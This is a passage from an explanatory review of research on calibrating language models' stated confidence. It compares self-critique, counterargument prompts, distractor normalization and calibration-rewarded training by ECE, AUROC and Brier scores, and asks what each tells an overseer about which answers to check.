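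The improvement in discrimination varies between models. When Damani and colleagues repeated the multi-step experiment with two other models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3-8B, AUROC reached only 0.58 in both. The original model's 0.69 was also lower than the 0.72 from the word probabilities of the model with ordinary training. For an overseer who can see those probabilities, RLCR mostly improves calibration.

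### Self-critique against training

These results don't show whether a model could have done as well by criticizing its own answers without any training. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared self-critique with training in *CritiCal*. In their self-critique method, a model answers a question, states its confidence, and looks for ambiguities and gaps in its reasoning before revising both its answer and its confidence. In their training method, also called CritiCal, a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compares a smaller model's reasoning with a reference solution and explains whether that model's confidence was too high or too low. The smaller model then learns from about 2,000 of these critiques.

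The next table shows results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. The third row for each model shows its results after the researchers trained it without critiques, on targets of 80% confidence for right answers and 20% for wrong ones.

| | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| No critique | 65.1% | 0.226 | 0.612 |
| Self-critique | 62.9% | 0.238 | 0.603 |
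| Training on numbers | 66.4% | 0.193 | 0.629 |
| Training on critiques | 69.0% | 0.179 | 0.644 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | | | |
| No critique | 58.5% | 0.261 | 0.559 |
| Self-critique | 57.6% | 0.278 | 0.541 |
| Training on numbers | 61.1% | 0.235 | 0.597 |
| Training on critiques | 66.8% | 0.176 | 0.630 |

Self-critique did poorly here and elsewhere. Zong and colleagues tested it with two models, three sets of questions and two ways of asking about confidence. ECE got worse in nine of the twelve comparisons and improved by at most 0.005 in the others. AUROC rose in six and fell in six. Over five rounds of critique, a Llama model became less confident and a Qwen model more confident. Neither the hint explanation nor the backfire explanation predicts both results on its own.

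This doesn't show that training beats counterarguments, however. GPT-4o had seen the reference solutions, so its critiques contained information that the self-critic lacked. The self-critic was also prompted to write a general review, in which it could defend its answer as easily as attack it. Zong and colleagues didn't test the instruction that helped Koriat and colleagues' volunteers, which was to write a reason against their own answer.

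It is also unclear how much the critiques improved the models' confidence. Training on numbers alone produced about 70% of the fall in Qwen's ECE and 30% of the fall in DeepSeek's. Critiques also made the models more accurate, and an overconfident model that gets more answers right will have a lower ECE even if its confidence stays the same. Qwen's accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points while its ECE fell by 4.7, and DeepSeek's rose by 8.3 while its ECE fell by 8.5, so most of the gain in calibration could have come from better answers. AUROC also rose, but the percentages imply a test of just 229 questions, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

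On a set of altered mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model's AUROC was 0.27 before training and 0.33 afterwards, both worse than chance. An overseer would have found more errors by checking the answers the model was most confident about than the ones it was least confident about.

Damani and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on their multi-step questions. They tested a model trained with the ordinary reward and one trained with the calibrated reward, each with and without an instruction to analyze where its answer could be wrong.

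| | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary reward, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Calibrated reward, no analysis | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Calibrated reward, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The analysis helped both models a little, and the reward helped far more. These results are good evidence against relying on a prompt alone, at least for a small model whose confidence is always near 100%. They don't show that the analysis was unnecessary during training, because the model in the third row practiced it throughout training and was told to skip it only for the test. The model may have learned from that practice which answers to doubt.

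### Confidence that barely varies

Rewarding calibration also has a weakness because a model learns only from the confidence figures it writes during training, and most models write very few low ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three recent open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence.

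They prove that the pressure to write a figure more often is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on a question and writes only 95% or 30%. Writing 30% earns a much better calibration reward. But if the model writes it once in 100 attempts, the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if it wrote both figures equally often. Training can then get stuck on a few high numbers, or only shift the model between them until the average looks right.

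Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't rise, which is what a uniform shift would produce. The trained model's success rate was 39% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was less than 10% lower. The final results were better, however, with an average AUROC across eight mathematics tests of 0.82 with RLCR, compared with 0.73 after ordinary training and 0.72 before any training. Some discrimination evidently did develop, even if the model rarely reported low confidence.

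Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They have the model answer each question 50 times and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, the target is 65% for its right answers and 15% for its wrong ones. They then train the model on equal numbers of answers for each target. It learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't learn to copy mistakes.

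Adding this stage to RLCR raised average AUROC on the mathematics tests from 0.82 to 0.86 and cut ECE from 0.145 to 0.086. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. AUROC and ECE also improved with each of the four other reward methods tested.

This suggests a modest use for counterarguments. If asking for objections makes a model that always reports 95% confidence occasionally report 40%, reinforcement learning can reward the low figures that turn out to be justified. The request wouldn't need to produce good confidence estimates by itself. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and it would help only if the request made confidence more varied. Lowering every figure from 95% to 75% would still leave reinforcement learning with no differences in confidence to reward.

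### Rewarding the counterarguments

Damani and colleagues have already come close to training a model to argue against its answers with calibration as the reward. During training on the multi-step questions, they prompted the model to answer, then point out where its thinking could be wrong, then state its confidence. They asked for specific doubts and any alternative approaches that might lead to a different answer, and forbade suggestions for fixing the answer. They also let the model say it couldn't find more doubts, which should reduce the risk of padding the list with weak ones.

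Damani and colleagues didn't set out to test counterarguments, but some of their other experiments bear on the question. In one, they started from a model with ordinary training and used the calibration reward to train only its analysis and confidence figure, not its answers. This is almost exactly what a developer would do to get useful confidence estimates from an existing model. ECE fell to 0.08, so the model had learned roughly how often it was wrong, but AUROC was only 0.53, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score was 0.24, no better than assigning every answer 62% confidence, the model's overall accuracy. Damani and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may have left the model's outputs too uniform to learn from, which fits Wang and colleagues' account.

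The reward can also improve calibration without producing good arguments. For mathematics, a simpler prompt asked the model to reason about its uncertainty, and the analyses stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps. ECE still fell to 0.10. The researchers then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write careful step-by-step checks of 500 solutions, and trained the smaller model on these before reinforcement learning. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78. Better arguments may therefore help with discrimination, although these were checks of whether each step was right, not one-sided lists of objections.

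To see whether the analyses contained useful information, the researchers trained separate classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. Small classifiers did better when given RLCR outputs, which included an analysis, than when given ordinary outputs. A classifier as large as the model itself did about equally well with either. The analysis apparently stated reasons for doubt that a larger classifier could already find in the solution.

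Wu and colleagues also had a model explain its doubts under a calibration reward, in a version where it rated each claim in a solution separately. But in the sample they print, each explanation comes after its rating. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can't affect that rating.

A good test would therefore have the model commit to an answer, write objections to it and then state its confidence. It would need questions with known answers, a bounded reward for both calibration and accuracy, and a model that already uses a wide range of confidence levels. It would also need two control groups, trained with the same reward, in which copies of the model write either reasons for their answers or no reasons at all. Without these controls, any improvement might come from the reward or the extra text rather than the objections. AUROC would matter more than ECE, since the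 reward can bring ECE close to zero even if the objections don't help.

The hardest part would be rewarding good objections. RLCR scores only the answer and the stated confidence, so a vague objection gets the same reward as a precise one if the same confidence follows it. A developer could have a second model read the objections and estimate the chance that the answer is right, then reward the first model when that estimate is accurate. But the first model might learn to use one stock objection for answers it expects to be wrong and another for the rest. The second model would soon learn what each objection signals, and a human overseer would still not know what was wrong with the answer.

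## Can prompted counterarguments tell right answers from wrong ones?

If counterarguments correct one-sided thinking, they should lower a model's confidence more when its answer is wrong than when it is right. If they only work as a hint, confidence should fall equally in both cases.

### Several answers before a probability

The first attempt to borrow the human method improved calibration but did little for discrimination. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) took the idea from Lord and colleagues' work on considering the opposite. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked five models for two or four possible answers to each question, with a probability for each, and counted the answer the model rated most probable as its answer. The models gave no reasons, so the method was closer to Hirt and Markman's alternatives than to Koriat and colleagues' objections. The table shows results for four of the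 models on science exam questions.

| | ECE, one answer | ECE, four answers | ECE, one answer rescaled | Accuracy of answers kept, one → four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.084 | 0.744 → 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.084 | 0.843 → 0.815 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.776 → 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.648 → 0.648 |

The last column is a relative of AUROC. It gives the accuracy of the answers an overseer keeps after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over every number they might discard. Asking for four answers cut ECE by between 46% and 76%, but this measure rose for only one of the four models. (It also depends on how many answers are right, so the falls could partly reflect worse answers.)

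Temperature scaling is a simpler remedy. It adjusts every confidence figure by the same formula, using one number fitted to past answers, without changing their order. Tian and colleagues fitted that number on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest. With this correction, the ordinary one-answer prompt was nearly as well calibrated as the four-answer prompt, and better calibrated for Llama 2.

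ECE can also hide large errors on individual answers, because overconfidence in some cancels underconfidence in others. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second measure, which combines the average shortfall from 100% confidence on right answers with the average confidence on wrong ones. Raising or lowering confidence in every answer by the same amount leaves this measure unchanged, because one average falls by as much as the other rises. The measure gets worse only when the gap between average confidence in right and wrong answers narrows.

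Zhao and colleagues tried seven alternatives to an ordinary prompt on one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, such as asking it to reason step by step. Four lowered ECE, but all seven made the second measure worse. The one that lowered ECE most, by having the model answer sub-questions first, cut it from 30.3% to 26.0% but raised the second measure from 54.6% to 66.0%. Their own prompt has the model list relevant facts and their sources, then reason about them before answering. It lowered ECE to 22.8% and the second measure to 47.0%. However, the confidence figures came from the model's word probabilities, which an overseer often can't see.

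### Reviewers told to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tested this question much more directly. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each proposed code change, or patch, and estimated the chance that it worked. It could read and search the code but couldn't run it. Ordinary reviewers judged whether the patch was correct. Bug-hunting reviewers had to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps, and report what they found before giving an estimate.

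| Ordinary → bug-hunting | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.40 | 0.34 → 0.20 |
| ECE | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Fall in confidence, working patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
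| Fall in confidence, broken patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| *p* for the difference between falls | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Calibration improved for all three models. With GPT-5.2-Codex, though, confidence fell by almost the same amount on working and broken patches, as the hint objection predicts. With the other two, confidence fell more on broken patches than on working ones, and AUROC rose.

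Neither of those differences was statistically significant. Only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's worked, so there were few to compare with the failures. If the true differences are as large as the observed ones, a new study would need about 270 tasks for an 80% chance of confirming Claude's difference, and about 440 for Gemini's.

The gain is also small in practice. Suppose an overseer has time to check 40 of Claude's 100 patches, 73 of which are broken. Checking 40 at random would find about 29 broken ones. If the reviewers' estimates follow roughly bell-shaped curves, checking the 40 patches rated least likely to work would find about 31 with an AUROC of 0.55 and about 33 with 0.64. The bug hunt did more to prevent confident mistakes. Across the three models, the share of broken patches that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%, although lowering every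 estimate by the same amount would also produce some of that drop.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues compared the bug hunt with rescaling the ordinary reviewers' estimates. They used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert stated confidence into a probability of success. Rescaling gave an ECE of 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug hunt. But they don't describe testing the curve on new tasks, and a near-zero ECE is easy to get on the tasks it was fitted to. When estimates barely separate working patches from broken ones, the best-fitting curve moves nearly every estimate close to 35%, the overall success rate.

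The curve would do worse on new tasks. If it were fitted on 50 tasks and tested on another 50, the success rates of the two sets would typically differ by about 8 percentage points by chance. An ECE of around 0.08 would still be far better than 0.30, so the conclusion probably holds. The main disadvantage of rescaling is that the overseer needs a record of which earlier patches worked, which the bug hunt doesn't require.

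An overseer with that record could get better Brier scores than the bug hunters did for all three models, without any reviewers, by rating every patch at its model's overall success rate. This would score 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

These tasks also favored any method that lowers confidence, because the models failed most of them. On easier tasks, lowering confidence could make calibration worse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, but the models were underconfident on the easiest sets. In one task, models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Their average estimate was 34.2% for within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and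 80.5% for within 20 years, when it was 92.0%. Lowering both estimates would improve the first and worsen the second. Michael and colleagues suggest that prompts for self-criticism might help, but they didn't test any.

### Doubt that carries no information

Kaddour and colleagues also had agents estimate the chance of success before any patch existed, from the task description and the existing code. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. So Claude's bug hunters, which studied the finished patch, were no better at telling success from failure than agents that had never seen it, which makes Claude's improvement look less impressive.

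Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures reviewers and that hunting for bugs counteracts this. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the early agent gave a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure anyone could find the right setting name without outside documentation. The ordinary reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed. On this account, hunting for bugs mostly corrects overconfidence caused by seeing the patch. This is close to Koriat and colleagues' idea that people stop looking for contrary evidence once they favor an answer.

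Models can also become much less confident without getting better at telling success from failure. When agents assessed Claude's work in progress, their average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, while AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Confidence dropped by 46 points on tasks Claude went on to solve and 38 points on tasks it failed, so a larger drop was, if anything, weak evidence that Claude would succeed.

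Combining estimates cautiously can make them worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the patch gave an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher gave a worse ECE, 0.44, but an AUROC of 0.68, the best for any model or method in the study.

Besides having different instructions, the bug hunters took an average of 23 steps per patch, compared with 13 for ordinary reviewers, and cost more than twice as much. Kaddour and colleagues did not test ordinary reviewers that spent as long reading the code, so the extra reading might explain any improvement.

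### Rating the rivals separately

Sieck and colleagues reduced students' overconfidence by having them rate each answer to a question separately, then dividing each rating by the total. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) built a similar method for language models, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DiNCo), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They point out that a model that has never heard of Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that Kang was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that it was 1990. Kang can't have been born in both years, so the total of 120% shows that the model doesn't know.

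DiNCo works as follows:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It produces rival answers, called distractors. If the program can see word probabilities, it collects the most probable alternatives. Otherwise it asks the model for a list.
3. The model rates its answer and each rival in separate prompts, so no rating can influence another.
4. A small language model that recognizes contradictions gives less weight to rivals that repeat one another or are compatible with the answer.
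5. The program divides the answer's rating by the weighted total of all the ratings, or by 1 if the total is lower than that.
6. It averages the result with the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer.

The fifth step is the part that resembles a counterargument:

normalized confidence = rating of answer ÷ max(1, rating of answer + Σ weight × rating of rival)

If the model gives 60% each to its own answer and two full rivals, the total is 1.8 and its confidence falls to 33%. If it gives 95% to its own answer and 2% to each rival, the total is 0.99 and its confidence stays at 95%. So confidence falls most on questions where the model gives high confidence to conflicting answers. This is a differential shift if the model also tends to get those questions wrong.

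To check this, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had the open model Qwen3-8B rate ten claims for each of 1,000 trivia questions. The ratings for a question added up to more, on average, when the model had answered it wrongly. They conclude that models are most suggestible, meaning most ready to believe a claim because it was presented to them, where they know least. But the two groups overlapped a good deal, with many right answers also having totals above 100% and some wrong ones having totals near zero. Wrong answers are also an imperfect sign of ignorance, because a model can guess correctly or learn a misconception well.

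The next table gives ECE and then AUROC. The two larger models answered a harder set of factual questions.

| ECE / AUROC | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the answer alone | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.409 / 0.617 |
| Agreement among ten attempts | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
| Normalized rating (steps 1 to 5) | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.105 / 0.662 |
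| DiNCo | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |
| DiNCo, from text only | – | 0.161 / 0.605 | 0.079 / 0.697 |

Normalizing raised AUROC for all three models, so it did more than lower every rating. This is better evidence than the bug hunt that ratings shifted differently for right and wrong answers. Normalizing also required no training or record of past accuracy.

But every rating in the table except those in the last row comes from the model's word probabilities. The last row is for an overseer who sees only text, so the program has to use written percentages instead. In that row, DiNCo's AUROC was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini. Asking the question ten times and counting matching answers also needs only text, and its AUROC was about 0.75 for both models, so that overseer would find more errors by using this method and ignoring the rivals.

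The rivals also have to contradict the original answer. Without the contradiction check, the normalized rating's AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.853 to 0.778, which is worse than rating the answer alone. A paraphrase of the right answer also gets a high rating, and the program counts it as evidence against the answer.

The separate prompts also seem important. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tried Tian and colleagues' approach, asking the model for ten guesses and their probabilities in a single reply. For five of the six models in their main comparisons, AUROC was lower than when the model rated its answer alone. They argue that a model that sees every candidate at once can use simple arithmetic to make the probabilities add up, which hides the inconsistency that would have shown its ignorance. Hu and Simmons' volunteers also saw all the candidates at once, and they became slightly more confident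 after dividing 100% among all the possible outcomes.

### Reasons for and against in forecasting

Forecasting is a natural test of written counterarguments, since good human forecasters are supposed to weigh both sides. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, such as whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy that year. All four models had finished training before the outcomes were known. The researchers compared an ordinary request for a probability with 37 variations.

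| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 13.4 points | – |
| Pros and cons | 15.2 points | −0.009 |
| Premortem (imagine the forecast failed and explain why) | 15.4 points | −0.008 |
| Self-critique | 16.5 points | −0.004 |
| Simulated debate | 13.9 points | −0.003 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 13.7 points | 0.000 |

None of these changes in Brier score was statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible, because the margin of error includes an improvement of up to about 0.02 for pros and cons, compared with average model scores between 0.21 and 0.23.

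The middle column fits the hint objection less well. If asking for objections prompts the model to sound less sure, its forecasts should have moved towards 50%. They moved slightly away, and an explicit warning about overconfidence barely changed them. But the forecasts averaged only 13 points from 50%, so they may not have been overconfident to begin with, which would have left counterarguments little to correct.

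Only two of the 37 variations had a significant effect, and both made the forecasts worse. Prompting for Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a probability as evidence comes in, raised the Brier score by 0.030. Telling the model to propose, evaluate and select raised it by 0.033. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and combined several prompts, but again found nothing that reliably helped.

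Making forecasts agree with one another, which is the principle behind DiNCo, also seems to do little for their accuracy. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but AI forecasts often break this rule. In one test in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a correction removed about 85% of this inconsistency but improved the Brier score by less than 3%, from 0.152 to 0.148. A forecaster can be consistent and still wrong, so consistency helps most when contradictions are a sign of ignorance, as they seem to be with trivia questions.

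### Newer models

Newer models have since overtaken all the models used in these tests. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tests a form of self-doubt on more recent Gemini models, including Gemini 4.0 Argon. The prompt asks the model to draft a full answer, then list two to four claims that must all be true if the answer is right and give each a probability. The model rechecks the claim it is least sure of and changes its answer only if it finds a definite error.

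On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this reduced overconfidence by 11 to 21 points in the four models tested. Argon's Brier score improved from 0.438 to 0.344, and the smallest model's improved from 0.704 to 0.472. Accuracy rose by one to five percentage points.

Much of the fall in confidence could come from arithmetic, however. The prompt tells the model to multiply the probabilities of its claims, so three claims at 80%, 75% and 80% give a final confidence of 48%. It also caps final confidence at 80% when any claim is below 85%. Both rules would lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. Bui doesn't report AUROC or results for the multiplication without the recheck, so we can't tell whether the models doubted their right answers or their wrong ones. All four models would still have scored better, at 0.25, by giving 50% confidence every time.

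Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested whether models notice flaws in their own work, without measuring confidence. They collected 212 real code changes that each introduced a defect repaired only in a later change. In one case, a change to the testing tool Pytest relied on a marker file that some Python installations don't create. The change passed review, and users reported the breakage 23 days later.

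Eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, attempted the original tasks without being told about the defects. On average they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% while also avoiding the defect. When the researchers described the defect to them, their average success rate was 91.2%. So the models could usually handle the defects but usually failed to identify them on their own.

Asking for more care had mixed results. A prompt to anticipate problems raised how often Claude Opus 5 completed the task without the defect from 24.5% to 35.8%, but prompts of this kind often made models worse at the original task. Popular ready-made instructions for reviewing code didn't raise the rate. Patel and colleagues counted only the one defect that developers later fixed, so the reviews may have caught others. Still, these defects mattered to real users, and an overseer who read a clean review would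 have had no warning of them.

### When an objection adds information

A model that reads nothing new and runs no checks can't learn anything about the world by arguing with itself. But an overseer can still learn something from an objection if it brings out knowledge that wasn't reflected in the model's stated confidence. For the objection to be informative, the model must be more likely to raise it when its answer is wrong than when it is right.

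One of Kaddour and colleagues' bug hunters did this well. A patch for a library catalog added a missing identifier to a list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug hunter gave it 25% after following the code further and finding that a later function would drop the field from the output anyway. The patch failed. The ordinary reviewer hadn't taken that code into account, and an overseer could confirm the objection in a minute. In another case, a bug hunter gave 85% to a patch that also failed, and wrote only of "minor concerns", which could be said of almost any patch.

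Bui found a similar contrast when models had to list evidence for their claims. Listing evidence helped when a model could point to something definite, such as a test it had run or a passage in the question. On exam questions without tools, models often wrote filler such as "checked manually", and accuracy fell slightly.

It may also matter whether the model is free to raise no objection. Zhao and colleagues had a GPT-3 model list facts and reflect on them, but didn't ask it for doubts. It still volunteered a doubt in 8.8% of its answers, for example that the evidence was insufficient. Only 25% of those answers were right, compared with 67% of the rest. That works out to doubts about 18% of its wrong answers and 3.5% of its right ones, a ratio of about five to one. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the ratio was only about 1.5 to one.

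Some of that difference arises because replies that the question was impossible to answer were marked wrong. The doubts also missed more than four fifths of the errors. But because only one answer in eleven carried a doubt, an overseer can at least use the doubts to decide which answers to check first. When a prompt demands an objection to every answer, the overseer learns nothing from the presence of an objection, and can separate right answers from wrong ones only if the objections to wrong answers are recognizably better. Damani and colleagues' prompt let the model say that it had no more doubts, so the objections it produced are closer to volunteered doubts.

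## Does the calibration hold on unfamiliar tasks?

In 1983, Fischhoff and colleagues warned that people who learn to lower their confidence on hard questions may become underconfident on easy ones. A language model that learns to do this could have the same problem.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer, and generating counterarguments lowers this to 60% for every answer. The model is then calibrated on tasks where 60% of its answers are right. The table shows what happens on easier and harder tasks, and compares this uniform shift with a differential shift that gives 80% confidence to right answers and 30% to wrong ones.

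| Answers that are right | No counterarguments | Uniform shift | Differential shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 points overconfident or underconfident: under | 35 points under | 17.5 points under |
| 60% | 30 points over | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 60 points over | 30 points over | 15 points over |

("Over" means overconfident and "under" means underconfident, so the model in the top row starts out 5 points underconfident.)

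The uniform shift improves calibration when fewer than 75% of the answers are right and worsens it when more are. An overseer who doesn't know how hard the new tasks are can't tell whether the shift is helping or hurting.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports this asymmetry in real models. Formulas for rescaling confidence that were learned on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, consistently improved calibration on a harder set, GSMHard, but formulas learned on GSMHard generally made calibration worse on GSM8K. A correction that is too small still reduces a model's overconfidence, but one that is too large can make it underconfident.

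The differential shift does better because average confidence rises and falls with accuracy. Confidence is 50 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so each extra point of accuracy raises average confidence by half a point. With a wider gap, average confidence would follow accuracy more closely. AUROC is 1 in all three rows, so the overseer can still tell which answers to check.

But this assumes that the model can still recognize its wrong answers. On an unfamiliar subject, it may not know enough to see why they are wrong, like Walters and colleagues' analyst who doesn't know that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. If it finds no serious objections and leaves every answer at 80% confidence when 30% are right, it will be 50 points overconfident, which is worse than with the uniform shift.

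A model might also learn a reason for doubt that applies to only one kind of task. Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed to answer. Checking for missing text is a good way to judge those answers, but it doesn't help when a question comes with no text.

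### People trained with feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether people who had practiced with feedback were also better calibrated on other tasks. They found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. Cutting the training from 11 sessions to three gave the same pattern.

Koriat and colleagues emphasized the failures, while Fischhoff and colleagues were somewhat reassured by the modest successes. Both readings are reasonable. Some transfer doesn't show that people had become better at judging what they know, because people who had only learned to state lower confidence would also improve on other tasks where they were overconfident.

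Fischhoff and colleagues also considered a lecture on probabilities and common biases, which should prepare people for any task, but wrote that it didn't seem to work. Moore and colleagues had more success with an hour of training, but their volunteer forecasters kept answering the same kind of question about world events.

### Models rewarded for calibration

Damani and colleagues developed RLCR, a training method that rewards a model for both correct answers and calibrated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step questions from the HotpotQA dataset, then tested it on six other datasets without further training. The table compares the model before and after RLCR training.

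| New questions | Right answers after RLCR | ECE, untrained → RLCR | AUROC, untrained → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.00 → 0.30 | 0.62 → 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.37 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.49 → 0.19 | 0.59 → 0.72 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 41.5% | 0.51 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
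| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On new questions, its calibration error was seven times as large. Its discrimination was almost as good on average, but poor on the science questions and obscure facts.

The errors look much like the ones Fischhoff and colleagues feared. ECE is lowest on TriviaQA, where accuracy is closest to the 62.1% that the model achieved on HotpotQA, and highest on the easiest and hardest sets. ECE doesn't show the direction of an error, but only 9% of the CommonsenseQA answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the 0.30. The rest must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, by the same reasoning, at least 0.22 of the 0.34 is overconfidence. (The match with training isn't exact, because the model got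 only 44% right on questions with paragraphs removed, which were the kind it trained on.)

A model that wrote 62% on every answer would have had an average ECE of 0.24 on the six new sets, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. But its AUROC would have been 0.5, and its Brier score would have been 0.25, compared with RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's main advantage over a fixed number was that it tended to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

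The untrained model's perfect ECE on CommonsenseQA is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems. On SimpleQA, its average confidence was apparently about 95%, although only 13.5% of its answers were right. A model that is nearly always very confident will look well calibrated on any set it finds easy. Damani and colleagues make the same point about the model they trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA and 0.88 on SimpleQA.

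RLCR also gave better results on new questions with two other models. For OLMo 2, average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65 and ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.20. For Qwen3-8B, average AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71 and ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.17. A separate classifier that learned to judge the ordinary model's answers had an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA but only 0.58 on the new sets.

Training on mathematics carried over less well. On five sets of other questions, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.60 and ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.25. When the model first learned from a stronger model's step-by-step checks, AUROC improved to 0.66 and ECE to 0.18, but accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The researchers found that the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. AUROC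 then fell to 0.62, perhaps because those errors had been easy to spot.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger test of whether calibration learned on mathematics carries over to other subjects. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics sets and eight general ones, including trivia and questions about passages of text. Their preliminary training stage, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale.

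| | ECE, mathematics → general | AUROC, mathematics → general |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.34 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.66 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.32 → 0.52 | 0.73 → 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.31 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 → 0.18 | 0.86 → 0.71 |

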